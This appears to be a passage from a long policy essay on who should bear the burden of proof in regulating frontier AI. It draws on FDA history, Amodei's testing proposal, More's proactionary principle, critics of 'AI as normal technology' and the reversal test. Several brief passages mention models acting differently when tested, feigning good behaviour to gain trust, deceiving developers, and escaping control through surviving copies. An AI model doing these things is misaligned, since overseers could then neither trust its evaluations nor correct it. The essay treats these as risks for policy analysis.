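When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims are likely to appear on television, their families can testify before Congress, and journalists can trace the injury to a particular official's decision. A patient who dies because a useful drug arrived three years late usually doesn't know that the drug was possible, and neither do the relatives. If companies never developed the drug, nobody can identify the people it would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a new drug, while hearings into its approvals had been too frequent to count.

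Officials therefore have a personal reason to wait, even if they care equally about both groups of patients. Seidman compares this to how people spend almost unlimited sums to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little, per life saved, on making mines safer. FDA reviewers also faced pressure to approve drugs. In 1974, eleven FDA scientists complained that their superiors always supported them when they recommended approval and often harassed them when they raised doubts. An official investigation later found that managers had improperly moved reviewers who were adversarial toward the industry.

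A burden of proof can also obscure the harm it causes. At Senate hearings in 1973, an FDA official testified that Americans were not missing any important drug whose safety and effectiveness had adequate support. Seidman notes that this claim was nearly a tautology, because the FDA considered support adequate only if it was good enough for approval. Another FDA official withdrew the claim a year later, after Wardell had drawn up lists of specific drugs. Wardell could make those lists because Britain had different rules, but a worldwide halt to AI development would leave no country with different rules for comparison.

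For AI, the bias towards visible victims could favour either side. Someone who dies because a pause delayed a cure is as hard to identify as the victims of a slow drug approval, which supports the decentralists' worry about over-planning. But the victims of a future AI catastrophe are hypothetical too, and Seidman warns that the bias leads to too little protection when most potential victims can't be identified. Politicians may well do too little about AI until a disaster happens, and then overreact.

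### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the EA Forum exchange about who should bear the burden of proof, one participant opposed putting it on developers and called drug approval a modern exception. The participant argued that society let inventors sell most technologies freely and restricted them only after the harm became obvious, as with DDT, leaded gasoline and asbestos. Food and medicine were special cases, the participant said, and even for medicine the United States did not require proof of safety until 1938. Another participant replied that builders and manufacturers now have to certify houses, bridges, electronics and toys. The first participant answered that those rules are based on decades of experience with the products, which nobody has with advanced AI.

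The history is broadly right, but it doesn't show that waiting was wise. Leaded gasoline and asbestos injured many people before governments acted, and some failures of AI might leave nobody able to act afterwards.

Planners still have to show that the drug model would work for AI. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, wants an FDA-style approval system. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he wants to change who has to prove safety and does not expect AI development to stop. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends that governments seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists groundwork they should pursue first.

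A large part of that groundwork is a testing method that everyone accepts. A drug company gives its product to one group of patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to another, then compares the results. This works because the company seeks approval for a particular use, dose and kind of patient. A frontier model has too many uses to test this way, which is also why Kaivanto doubted that sandboxes could cover such models. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

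Drug-style approval works much better for AI products with a defined use. The FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, prefers rules for specific applications of large language models to general rules for the models themselves. Such rules would suit a model that reads X-rays, but they would do less about a general-purpose model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because no particular application covers the abilities that make it dangerous.

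The harm from a bad drug is also limited. It injures people who take it, or their children, and stopping sales usually stops the damage. Peltzman could sensibly propose accepting more drug disasters for faster progress because society survives even terrible ones. In the threshold C/(C + L), C and L are roughly comparable for drugs, since holding back a good drug and approving a bad one both cause deaths on a similar scale. The harm from many AI failures would be limited in the same way, but the harm from a model that escaped human control might not be.

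Companies can withdraw some models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. Anthropic could suspend access because customers reach the models through its computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and no order can recall every copy. Thieves could also keep stolen weights. Even a prompt withdrawal would not undo harm the model had already done.

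Advocates of an "FDA for AI" could also draw on the thalidomide case. All the American victims who got the drug from domestic sources received it before approval, during nominal testing, so Congress added a check before human trials as well as one before sale. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally.

### Aviation, and Amodei's two proposals

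In another online discussion, a commenter who wanted AI companies to bear the burden of proof thought aviation was a better model than drugs, because the FDA has often blocked safe and effective medicines. Aviation regulators have a better reputation, but someone replied that they also have an easier job. Too much caution about aircraft mostly raises costs, which airlines pass on to passengers with few complaints, while too much caution about medicines leads to deaths. An AI regulator would face the same problem as drug regulators if the models it delayed could have helped to cure diseases, so copying aviation regulators would not automatically give it as good a reputation.

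In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei nevertheless bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

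Amodei accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so he earlier wanted companies only to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary rules that most compliance work can go to requirements that turn out to matter little. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, and that stricter ones might follow if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

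His essay is not entirely clear about whether a model could be sold if its test results were inconclusive. In one passage, he says the government should block models that fail to meet high standards of safety, which suggests that the developer must show that its model meets them. In another, he says the government may block a model if it determines, in light of the outside assessment, that the risks are unacceptable. Under that wording, the developer must submit to testing, but the government must show that the risks are unacceptable, so a model with inconclusive results could go on sale. The FDA's rule has been stricter since 1962. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described the most likely American regulator as one modelled on FINRA, the body through which the securities industry regulates its own brokers.

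Amodei wants the opposite change for drugs. A candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European counterpart, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. He expects AI to produce many more candidates, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, and thinks the present system would become backlogged. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests, and simulated comparison groups in place of some patients. He also wants them to consider more radical forms of accelerated approval for treatments that work unexpectedly well.

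Stricter rules for AI are compatible with looser rules for the drugs it designs, because prior expectations about safety and the quality of the evidence differ between the two. A regulator can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers and limit the damage if it fails, but nobody yet has an equally reliable test for a frontier model. Still, the claim that AI-designed drugs will be safe remains a prediction. Amodei's proposal to agree on standards in advance would leave the burden of proof on drug makers for now, since new methods would have to meet those standards before regulators dropped the old tests.

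## The proactionary principle: those who restrict must prove their case

Under Max More's proactionary principle, people may develop and use any new technology unless somebody makes a good enough case for restricting it. This reverses the burden of proof in American drug law. More drafted the principle in 2004, with examples mostly from chemicals and biotechnology, and writers on AI policy later took it up.

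### More's rules

In 2004, the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, held a meeting called the Vital Progress Summit. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. Participants thought the precautionary principle was biased against progress, and Max More drew on their discussions to write an alternative in *The Proactionary Principle*. He begins his first rule with the value of people's freedom to innovate and concludes: "The burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures."

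Six more rules cover how to weigh a proposed restriction. Officials should judge risks by the available science rather than popular fear, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and count the opportunities lost if people give up a technology. They may consider a restriction only if the possible harm is severe and significantly probable, and the extent of the restriction must be in proportion to the probable effects. When they choose between restrictions, they should put threats to human life before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible harms before temporary ones.

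A revision the following July, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), expanded the list to ten. Under the new rules, officials must hear everyone affected, use methods no more complex than necessary, and set a trigger for revisiting each decision. The clause on the burden of proof stayed the same in this revision and in the version of *The Proactionary Principle* that More circulated for final comments that November.

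More objects on legal grounds that the precautionary principle works like a preliminary injunction without a court. Activists can stop an activity without proving anything, and they are not liable if stopping it does harm. He prefers the common law, under which people are liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. The writer Kevin Kelly, discussing More's principle on his site The Technium, adds that the harm from inaction may stay hidden for a long time.

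### What a regulator would have to show

Suppose a government wants to license the largest AI training runs. Under More's rules, officials would first have to show, using explicit forecasts and disinterested experts, that unlicensed training carries a significant probability of severe harm. They would have to lower their estimate of the harm if people could adapt to it. They would then estimate the benefits lost through licensing, such as earlier cures, and compare the licence with other options, including doing nothing. They would also need evidence that the licence would work, because More favours the measures with the highest payoff relative to their cost.

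This last requirement can change the answer a great deal. Let r be the share of the danger that the licence removes, so that r is 1 for a perfect licence and 0 for a useless one. With p, C and L as before, the licence prevents an expected loss of rpL and has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worth having when

p > C/(C + rL).

If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1% for a perfect licence, about 2% for one that removes half the danger, and about 9% for one that removes a tenth. If the licence that removes a tenth of the danger also has a C one-tenth as large, its threshold is 1% again. More's demand for proportion can therefore favour a partial measure with a small C over doing nothing.

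More does not specify a standard of proof, and "significant" could mean 1% or 30%. If it means 30%, few proposals to restrain AI would get past the first step.

### From permissionless innovation to Howard

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularized a similar default as "permissionless innovation", the title of his 2014 book. He argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they would do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. His main example was the internet, which American officials in the 1990s largely left to private companies. *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, a 2022 draft on the Technology Liberation Front blog, presented AI policy as a choice between precautionary and proactionary defaults, with many hybrids in between. Another post on the blog urged Congress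 to set aside proposals for a new AI agency or a licensing scheme.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was far more hostile to precaution in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He called the precautionary principle deeply immoral and said that any slowing of AI would cause deaths. He also claimed that the principle's inventors had meant to stop civilian nuclear power, although it began as a response to pollution. Andreessen was right that delay can kill, but he treated the harm from over-planning as decisive and hardly considered under-planning, so his manifesto cannot settle which is worse.

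Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had made a more careful argument that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard 2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most powerful models. The paper concluded that uncertainty about the best rules should not delay action. Howard thought that perhaps it should, because the effects of such rules might be impossible to undo. He wanted regulators to follow the doctors' maxim "do no harm" and apply to AI rules the kind of caution that others want applied to AI.

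Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safe models must keep the full model from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service. The few companies with full access would then have an enormous advantage. If AI becomes as powerful as planners fear, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and perhaps nobody could take that power back. Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

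This argument is stronger than ordinary optimism about technology because it works even if AI turns out to be extremely powerful. Two of its premises are weaker. Howard reasoned that training a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But companies also use models internally, so even a rule about use would have to cover internal use. Howard also wrote that "we have time", and cited an estimate of less than 1% for transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. In May 2026, Thompson (2026) reported in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a 60% chance that AI could build better versions of itself by 2028. Even if Clark is much too confident, Howard's second premise is harder to defend now than it was in 2023.

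### AI as normal technology

The most developed current version of the decentralist position is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies must first build products around it and then reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the whole layout, and the productivity benefits were hard to see for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. If AI spreads as slowly, governments will have time to notice problems and respond.

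In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that more research could find out. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with a 10% forecast of nuclear war, which more observation would not make certain because the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold. They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. AI forecasters have neither similar past cases nor precise models, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates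 can differ by orders of magnitude.

Their case for placing the burden on planners is mainly political. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model limits freedom, while paying for better defences against AI risks does not, so the licence needs a stronger justification. A planner could reply that people endangered by a powerful model can also reasonably reject the controversial belief that the danger is negligible. The two cases still differ because the state itself imposes the licence requirement, but this difference matters less if the danger is large.

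Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage when something goes wrong. For example, they would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training to deal with fraudulent emails, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They reject "nonproliferation", which includes licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing model weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, so enforcement would become steadily more intrusive. If many products relied on a few models, one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

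Most of the resilience measures they list, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they admit that some, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. These exceptions weaken their appeal to robustness, by which they mean choosing policies that do no harm if their assumptions are wrong. No one can recall a published model, so a government that changed course later could only stop further releases.

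### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Thompson, a journalist, called the essay one of the wisest things he had read about AI, but asked what would happen if it was wrong. He thought the economic evidence supported it, since growth was average and US unemployment was under 5%, but he doubted that this evidence was a good guide to AI's dangers. He thought AI's unpredictable abilities could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They count a measure as more extraordinary if it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They argue that a measure needs stronger justification if it has more of these features.

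This position is more flexible than a flat rule against precaution. The two authors consider voluntary testing before release mild and American export controls on chips modest. They also ask advocates of stronger measures to say in advance how far they would go, for instance whether they would ban open models or restrict where researchers can travel. That seems fair, because planners cannot estimate the downsides of restrictions without knowing where they would stop.

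The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress, published the most detailed reply in 2025. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that speculative risks belong in a separate category. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Some unknown fact could prove decisive for either risk, so the group sees the difference between them as one of degree.

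The group also thinks that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. In early March 2020, some commentators doubted that the new coronavirus would cause a disaster, because the forecasts relied on assumptions that nobody had yet proved. The group warns against treating something as certainly safe because its risk is very uncertain. One successful alarm does not show that alarms are usually right, as the group recognises by mentioning the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But it is right on the narrower point that doubt about a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. In the asteroid example, astronomers took a 2% chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

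The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor judge the speed of change by the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and courts. The companies that build AI can use a new model in their own research at once, and if that speeds up the research, AI's abilities could grow long before the rest of the economy adapts. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that even if the effects are gradual at first, that doesn't mean AI resembles past technologies. The essay adds that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right, because the West cannot risk slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet.

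A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. A planner who wants such a law can point to victims, and so could probably meet even the burden of proof that More sets.

### Extinction under More's own rules

More's principle is less favourable to decentralists when the alleged harm is human extinction. He gives less weight to harms people can adapt to, and nobody can adapt to extinction. He also gives priority to human life and to irreversible harms. But he puts proven threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones, which favours decentralists. He does not explain which rules take precedence, so two people could apply all of them honestly and still disagree about whether to license AI.

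The hardest rule for planners to meet requires a harm to be both severe and significantly probable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends a different rule, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. If L is 99 times C, a 2% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify perfectly effective restraint, but an official who thought 2% insignificant would reject the restraint without comparing the costs. More also tells officials to favour measures with a high expected value, so the most consistent reading is that a smaller probability counts as significant when the harm is greater. On that reading, he and Price largely agree.

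The probability also depends on how people calculate it. In a 2023 essay, More listed eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI is deceptive, uncontrollable and self-improving. If all eight must hold and each has an independent 50% chance, the probability of disaster is 0.4%. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that disaster could happen in several ways, such as hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs, so the probabilities should be added. Five independent routes at 0.4% each give a total of about 1.9%. At L = 99C, that increase is enough to change the decision from permission to restraint.

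In a comment on Wood's post, More answered that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought a list of obstacles suited the particular scenario of AI doom. He also denied wanting AI as fast as possible, and pointed out that his essay proposed measures, including liability, product recalls and insurance, that would slow development compared with doing nothing. His main objection was to a central AI department, because he expected industry to capture it or its officials to become obstructive, as he thought had happened with American nuclear regulation. More and many planners therefore disagree about the remedy as much as about the danger.

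Other decentralists argue that restraint may itself be an existential risk. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, defended his view that advanced AI threatens everyone, while other participants emphasised the existential risk of not building it. If AI is needed to prevent some other catastrophe, C is much larger and the threshold rises. But under an even-handed version of More's rules, these participants would also have to provide evidence of which catastrophe AI would prevent and how soon.

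The evidence More demands may also be impossible to get. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that people do not need superhuman intelligence to discover any route to disaster that they can describe in detail. A very convincing warning might also lead people to avert the disaster, and those who can describe a workable route are reluctant to publish it. By contrast, when physicists warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could explain which materials would split and why. Planners could therefore be right about a danger and still be unable to provide a detailed scenario. They still need some evidence, because otherwise anyone could claim that a technology has dangers too subtle to describe. Indirect evidence, such as tests in which models deceive their developers, seems a reasonable substitute.

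### Correcting mistakes afterwards

Thierer, Howard, and Narayanan and Kapoor all rely to some degree on correcting mistakes after they appear. This often works. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. The loss was visible, the markets survived, and officials had a remedy they could impose.

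Correction can fail even when no one's survival is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, with social media, where researchers still dispute the extent of the harm and regulators have been slow to act. Howard cites leaded gasoline to show that a bad solution can last for decades if it makes money. He meant this as a warning about badly designed rules, but leaded gasoline was a product, and it stayed on sale even though its inventor had suffered lead poisoning and less harmful alternatives were possible.

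The people who gain from acting first are often not the people a mistake would harm. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that energy companies benefit from starting production early, while people worried about their water may prefer to wait for more certainty about the harm. More's answer is liability, which makes the company pay for the damage. But a company can lose only what it owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion risks causing $50 trillion of damage, the most it stands to lose in a lawsuit is 2% of that amount, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

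Loss of control over an AI is the hardest case to correct afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. In the first kind, governments might have to shut down data centres, networks or even power supplies, and remove the AI before turning them back on, because dormant copies could survive on other devices. Gruetzemacher finds very little research on what to do once control is lost.

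Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that mistakes should appear while they are still small. An organisation will not let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable at lesser ones, and a robot that steals paperclips because someone asked for them quickly will never be put in charge of a factory. This is a good reply for systems that are careless or take instructions too literally, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well in order to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that better detection tools can solve. If they are wrong, a good record on small tasks would not show that a system is safe with large ones.

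Resilience could make more mistakes correctable. Gruetzemacher suggests measures such as physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure, and thinks they are politically easier than a pause. But someone has to install them before the accident, and in their 2026 essay Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government efforts at resilience have been underwhelming. *Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course: governments avoid heavy regulation now but build the capacity to act once the need is clear. Without that capacity, decentralists who rely on fixing problems later are only predicting that someone will fix them, and they should have to show who would do it and how.

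## The reversal test and bias towards the status quo

Participants at the meeting that led to More's principle thought precaution was biased against progress. Such a bias could be status quo bias, an irrational preference for a state of affairs because it is the present one. Someone with this bias may demand too much evidence from innovators. But campaigners for a pause can make the same accusation against people who want AI development to carry on as it is. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for when the accusation is fair.

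### Experiments on status quo bias

The best-known evidence comes from *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), for which Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked them to divide a safety budget between better cars and better highways. When the question did not mention a current budget, 18% chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on highways. The share was 52% when the question described this split as the current one, and 16% when it described a different split as current.

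Across six such questions, 46 of 66 options followed the same pattern. Students chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when no option was, and least often when another option was. On average, two options that would split students evenly in a neutral question would split them about 59 to 41 if one was the status quo. Unpopular options gained the most from being the status quo.

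The students received no money for their answers, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. In 1986 only about 10% of Harvard employees enrolling for the first time chose the university's traditional health insurance plan, compared with 31% of those who had enrolled earlier. The gap remained among employees of similar ages, and only about 3% of employees switched plans each year. Some employees may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping a trusted doctor.

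*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans recruited online. The researchers registered their plans in advance and calculated that the original samples were often too small to measure the effect reliably. They found the bias in the questions about the safety budget, an investment and a job offer, but little or none in the question about the colour of a new car. They suggest that people already know which colours they like and lose nothing by switching. The effect was strongest for the safety budget, perhaps because participants assumed that many people had already examined the current one. The researchers therefore advise caution about claims that the bias is pervasive.

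Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, asked 137 students how strong the reasons should be for a university to require a certain number of credit hours for a degree. They put it at 6.4 on a nine-point scale when the requirement would be a change and 5.3 when it was already in force. For a new degree with no existing requirement, they put it at 5.6, not reliably different from 5.3. So the students seem to have demanded stronger reasons for change rather than accepted weaker ones for the status quo. In a second experiment, about an election, participants sought more information about the challenger than about the incumbent, apparently to look for flaws.

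These results suggest that people often put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change and hold them to a higher standard of proof. The results do not show that this is a mistake, since an existing budget may have survived scrutiny and a new one may have hidden problems. Calling a preference for the status quo irrational requires some way to distinguish it from reasonable caution.

### Bostrom and Ord's test

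In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) developed their method for debates about human enhancement. Suppose doctors could safely raise people's intelligence. Some critics expect the overall consequences to be bad, for example because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would say no. They must then believe that the present average is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

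Intelligence could take a wide range of values, and only a few of them can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one. Bostrom and Ord therefore place the burden on anyone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence to explain why the present value is so hard to improve on. If the critics cannot explain this, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The President's Council on Bioethics, for instance, had many worries about lengthening human life but did not want to shorten it, so Bostrom and Ord think it should have given an argument for the present lifespan.

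The test does not apply to someone who wants the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because it would give parents more control over their children's traits, and he seems to think they already have too much. His view may be wrong, but it does not assume that the current level of control happens to be the best one.

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of meeting the burden:

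- Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The change may cost more than it is worth. The metric system is better than American units, but switching could be very expensive.
- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.
- On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, there may be no reason to create people with better lives.

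They think all four fail for intelligence. Larger brains once required scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but neither limit matters as much now. Society would have to adjust once, for example by rewriting school curricula, but the benefits would last. Greater intelligence carries risks, but it could also bring gains that are hard to foresee, just as a tribe of early hominids could not have foreseen literature or modern medicine. People alive today would also benefit from being more intelligent themselves.

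A second version, the double reversal test, is meant to deal with all four answers at once. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. It seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident unless somebody intervenes. Should people poison the water again to prevent this?

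Almost everyone would say no. But leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for enhancement is strong even without the poison. Anyone who refuses to poison the water has already taken into account the difficulty of adjusting to higher intelligence and the risks that come with it.

### Clarke's criticisms and the wisdom of established patterns

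Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof they impose, that they overlook one way of meeting it, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

Their own paper shows why the burden needs clarifying. They define the test as requiring opponents to explain why no change would improve on the present value, which sounds like a demand to prove that the present value is best. Yet they accept the answer about metric units from somebody who thinks the metric system is better. They can fairly require only a good reason for leaving things alone, which is much easier to provide. Opponents who can't provide one look biased, but that doesn't show that the change would be good.

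Clarke also questions the example of the early hominids. With modern intelligence they would probably have lived longer, but they might not have been happier, since people in pre-industrial societies seem at least as happy as people in industrial ones. He adds that many biases affect human judgment in conflicting ways, so any claim about how they combine is speculative. Hofmann's *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (2019) contrasts status quo bias with an opposite tendency to favour things because they are new. Removing only one of two opposing biases could make a judgment worse.

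Bostrom and Ord concede that the reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. In some cases the present value is a local optimum. For example, if a person's welfare is exactly average, making that person either better or worse off increases inequality. The double reversal test seems to have had little use. Clarke knew of no philosopher who had applied it in print by 2016.

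Another possible answer to the test is that established arrangements contain wisdom nobody has put into words. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen argues that people evolved to resist change because they rarely understand its indirect effects, and a long-established practice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reasons for a custom may become clear only after an innovation has disrupted it, when it is too late to prevent the damage. Janhonen therefore does not accept that people who cannot explain their preference for the status quo must be mistaken. He is unsure whether defenders of an established tendency should have to show that it is still useful, or whether critics should have to show that it has become harmful.

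This is a reasonable argument for caution, but people could use it to defend almost any old practice, including harmful ones. It is more convincing when a practice has lasted a long time under conditions like today's and its failures would have been noticeable. It therefore gives at least some support to human institutions that developed without advanced AI, but hardly any to the current pace of AI development, which is only a few years old.

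### The pace of AI development

Bostrom and Ord's paper is about human enhancement, so the application to AI here is not theirs. The parameter is the pace of frontier development, meaning how fast the most capable models improve.

Under the reversal test, somebody who opposes slowing AI down must also say whether speeding it up would be good. If they answer that speeding up would also be bad, they have to explain why the present pace happens to be about right. Marc Andreessen, who thinks that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, would presumably say that speeding up would be good. He then doesn't have to defend the present pace, but he still has to show that faster is better.

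Similarly, somebody who opposes speeding up can be asked whether it would be good to slow down. PauseAI would say yes, and so would Amodei, who called for slower development in September. Somebody who says no owes the same explanation as the person who rejected both changes in the first case. The test therefore challenges only people who reject both changes. It cannot settle the disagreement between Andreessen and PauseAI, which is about whether faster AI development does more good than harm.

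Even people in the middle have less to justify if the changes they reject are large. Suppose that the best pace could be anything from zero to four times today's, with every value equally likely, and that results get steadily worse on either side of it. Someone who rejects both a 5% slowdown and a 5% speed-up must believe that the best pace is within 5% of today's, which has a probability of 2.5%. Someone who rejects both halving and doubling the pace only has to believe that the best pace is between half and double today's, which has a probability of 37.5% and so would not be much of a coincidence. Most proposals in the AI debate are large changes, and a complete halt certainly is.

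There is little reason to expect the present pace to be close to the best one. A decentralist could argue, following Hayek, that it reflects the knowledge of many companies, investors and customers, but they respond to their own gains and losses. Gans (2024) notes that economists usually worry about innovation being too slow, whereas those who call for a pause think AI adoption is too fast. Both concerns can be valid. Inventors receive only part of the benefit of their inventions, so they invest too little, and AI companies would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they take too much risk. These two effects are very unlikely to cancel out.

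### Today's technology or today's rate of change

So far, "status quo" has meant the present pace. Bostrom and Ord point out that the term can refer either to the current value of a parameter or to whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In their example, the two meanings differ when the poison is about to leave the water, because intelligence will rise unless somebody acts.

In AI, the status quo can mean either today's technology or today's rate of change. If it means today's technology, a pause keeps things as they are, and a developer has to justify building a much more powerful model. If it means today's rate of change, everyone already expects new models, and a planner who wants a pause has to justify interfering. Both sides can therefore sincerely hold that whoever wants a change bears the burden of proof. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, relies on the second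 reading when she appeals to how society treats other technologies. Bostrom claimed in 2026 that the status quo is itself deadly. If he is right, it isn't safe under either reading.

The reversal test also challenges different people under the two readings. If the parameter is the level of technology, it challenges campaigners who want to stop at today's models. Unless they would also like to go back to the weaker models of a few years ago, they have to explain why progress should stop here. They can answer that people have survived today's models, while nobody knows whether they would survive much stronger ones. This is a good reason, but campaigners could have given it at every earlier stage. To explain why the time to stop is now, they need evidence that the danger is growing as models become more capable.

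The experiments by Blanchar and colleagues suggest that how people read the status quo could affect how much evidence they demand. Someone who thinks of AI as a steady stream of new models may want strong evidence to justify a pause, while someone who thinks of it as the products now in use may want strong evidence to justify the next model. No experiment described here tested this for AI. But legislators who assign the burden to "whoever wants change" would still have to say which kind of change they mean.

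The double reversal test does not remove the ambiguity, because it can support either faster or slower development. Suppose a temporary shortage of chips threatens to slow AI development, and a government pays for new factories to keep up the present pace. When the shortage ends, the extra factories will push the pace above today's. If it would be wrong to close them, there is a case for building them now, even without a shortage. Now suppose instead that a temporary glut of cheap chips threatens to speed up development, and the government limits the largest training runs to hold the pace steady. When the glut ends, keeping the limits will push the pace below today's. If it would be right to keep them, there is a case for introducing them now, even without a glut.

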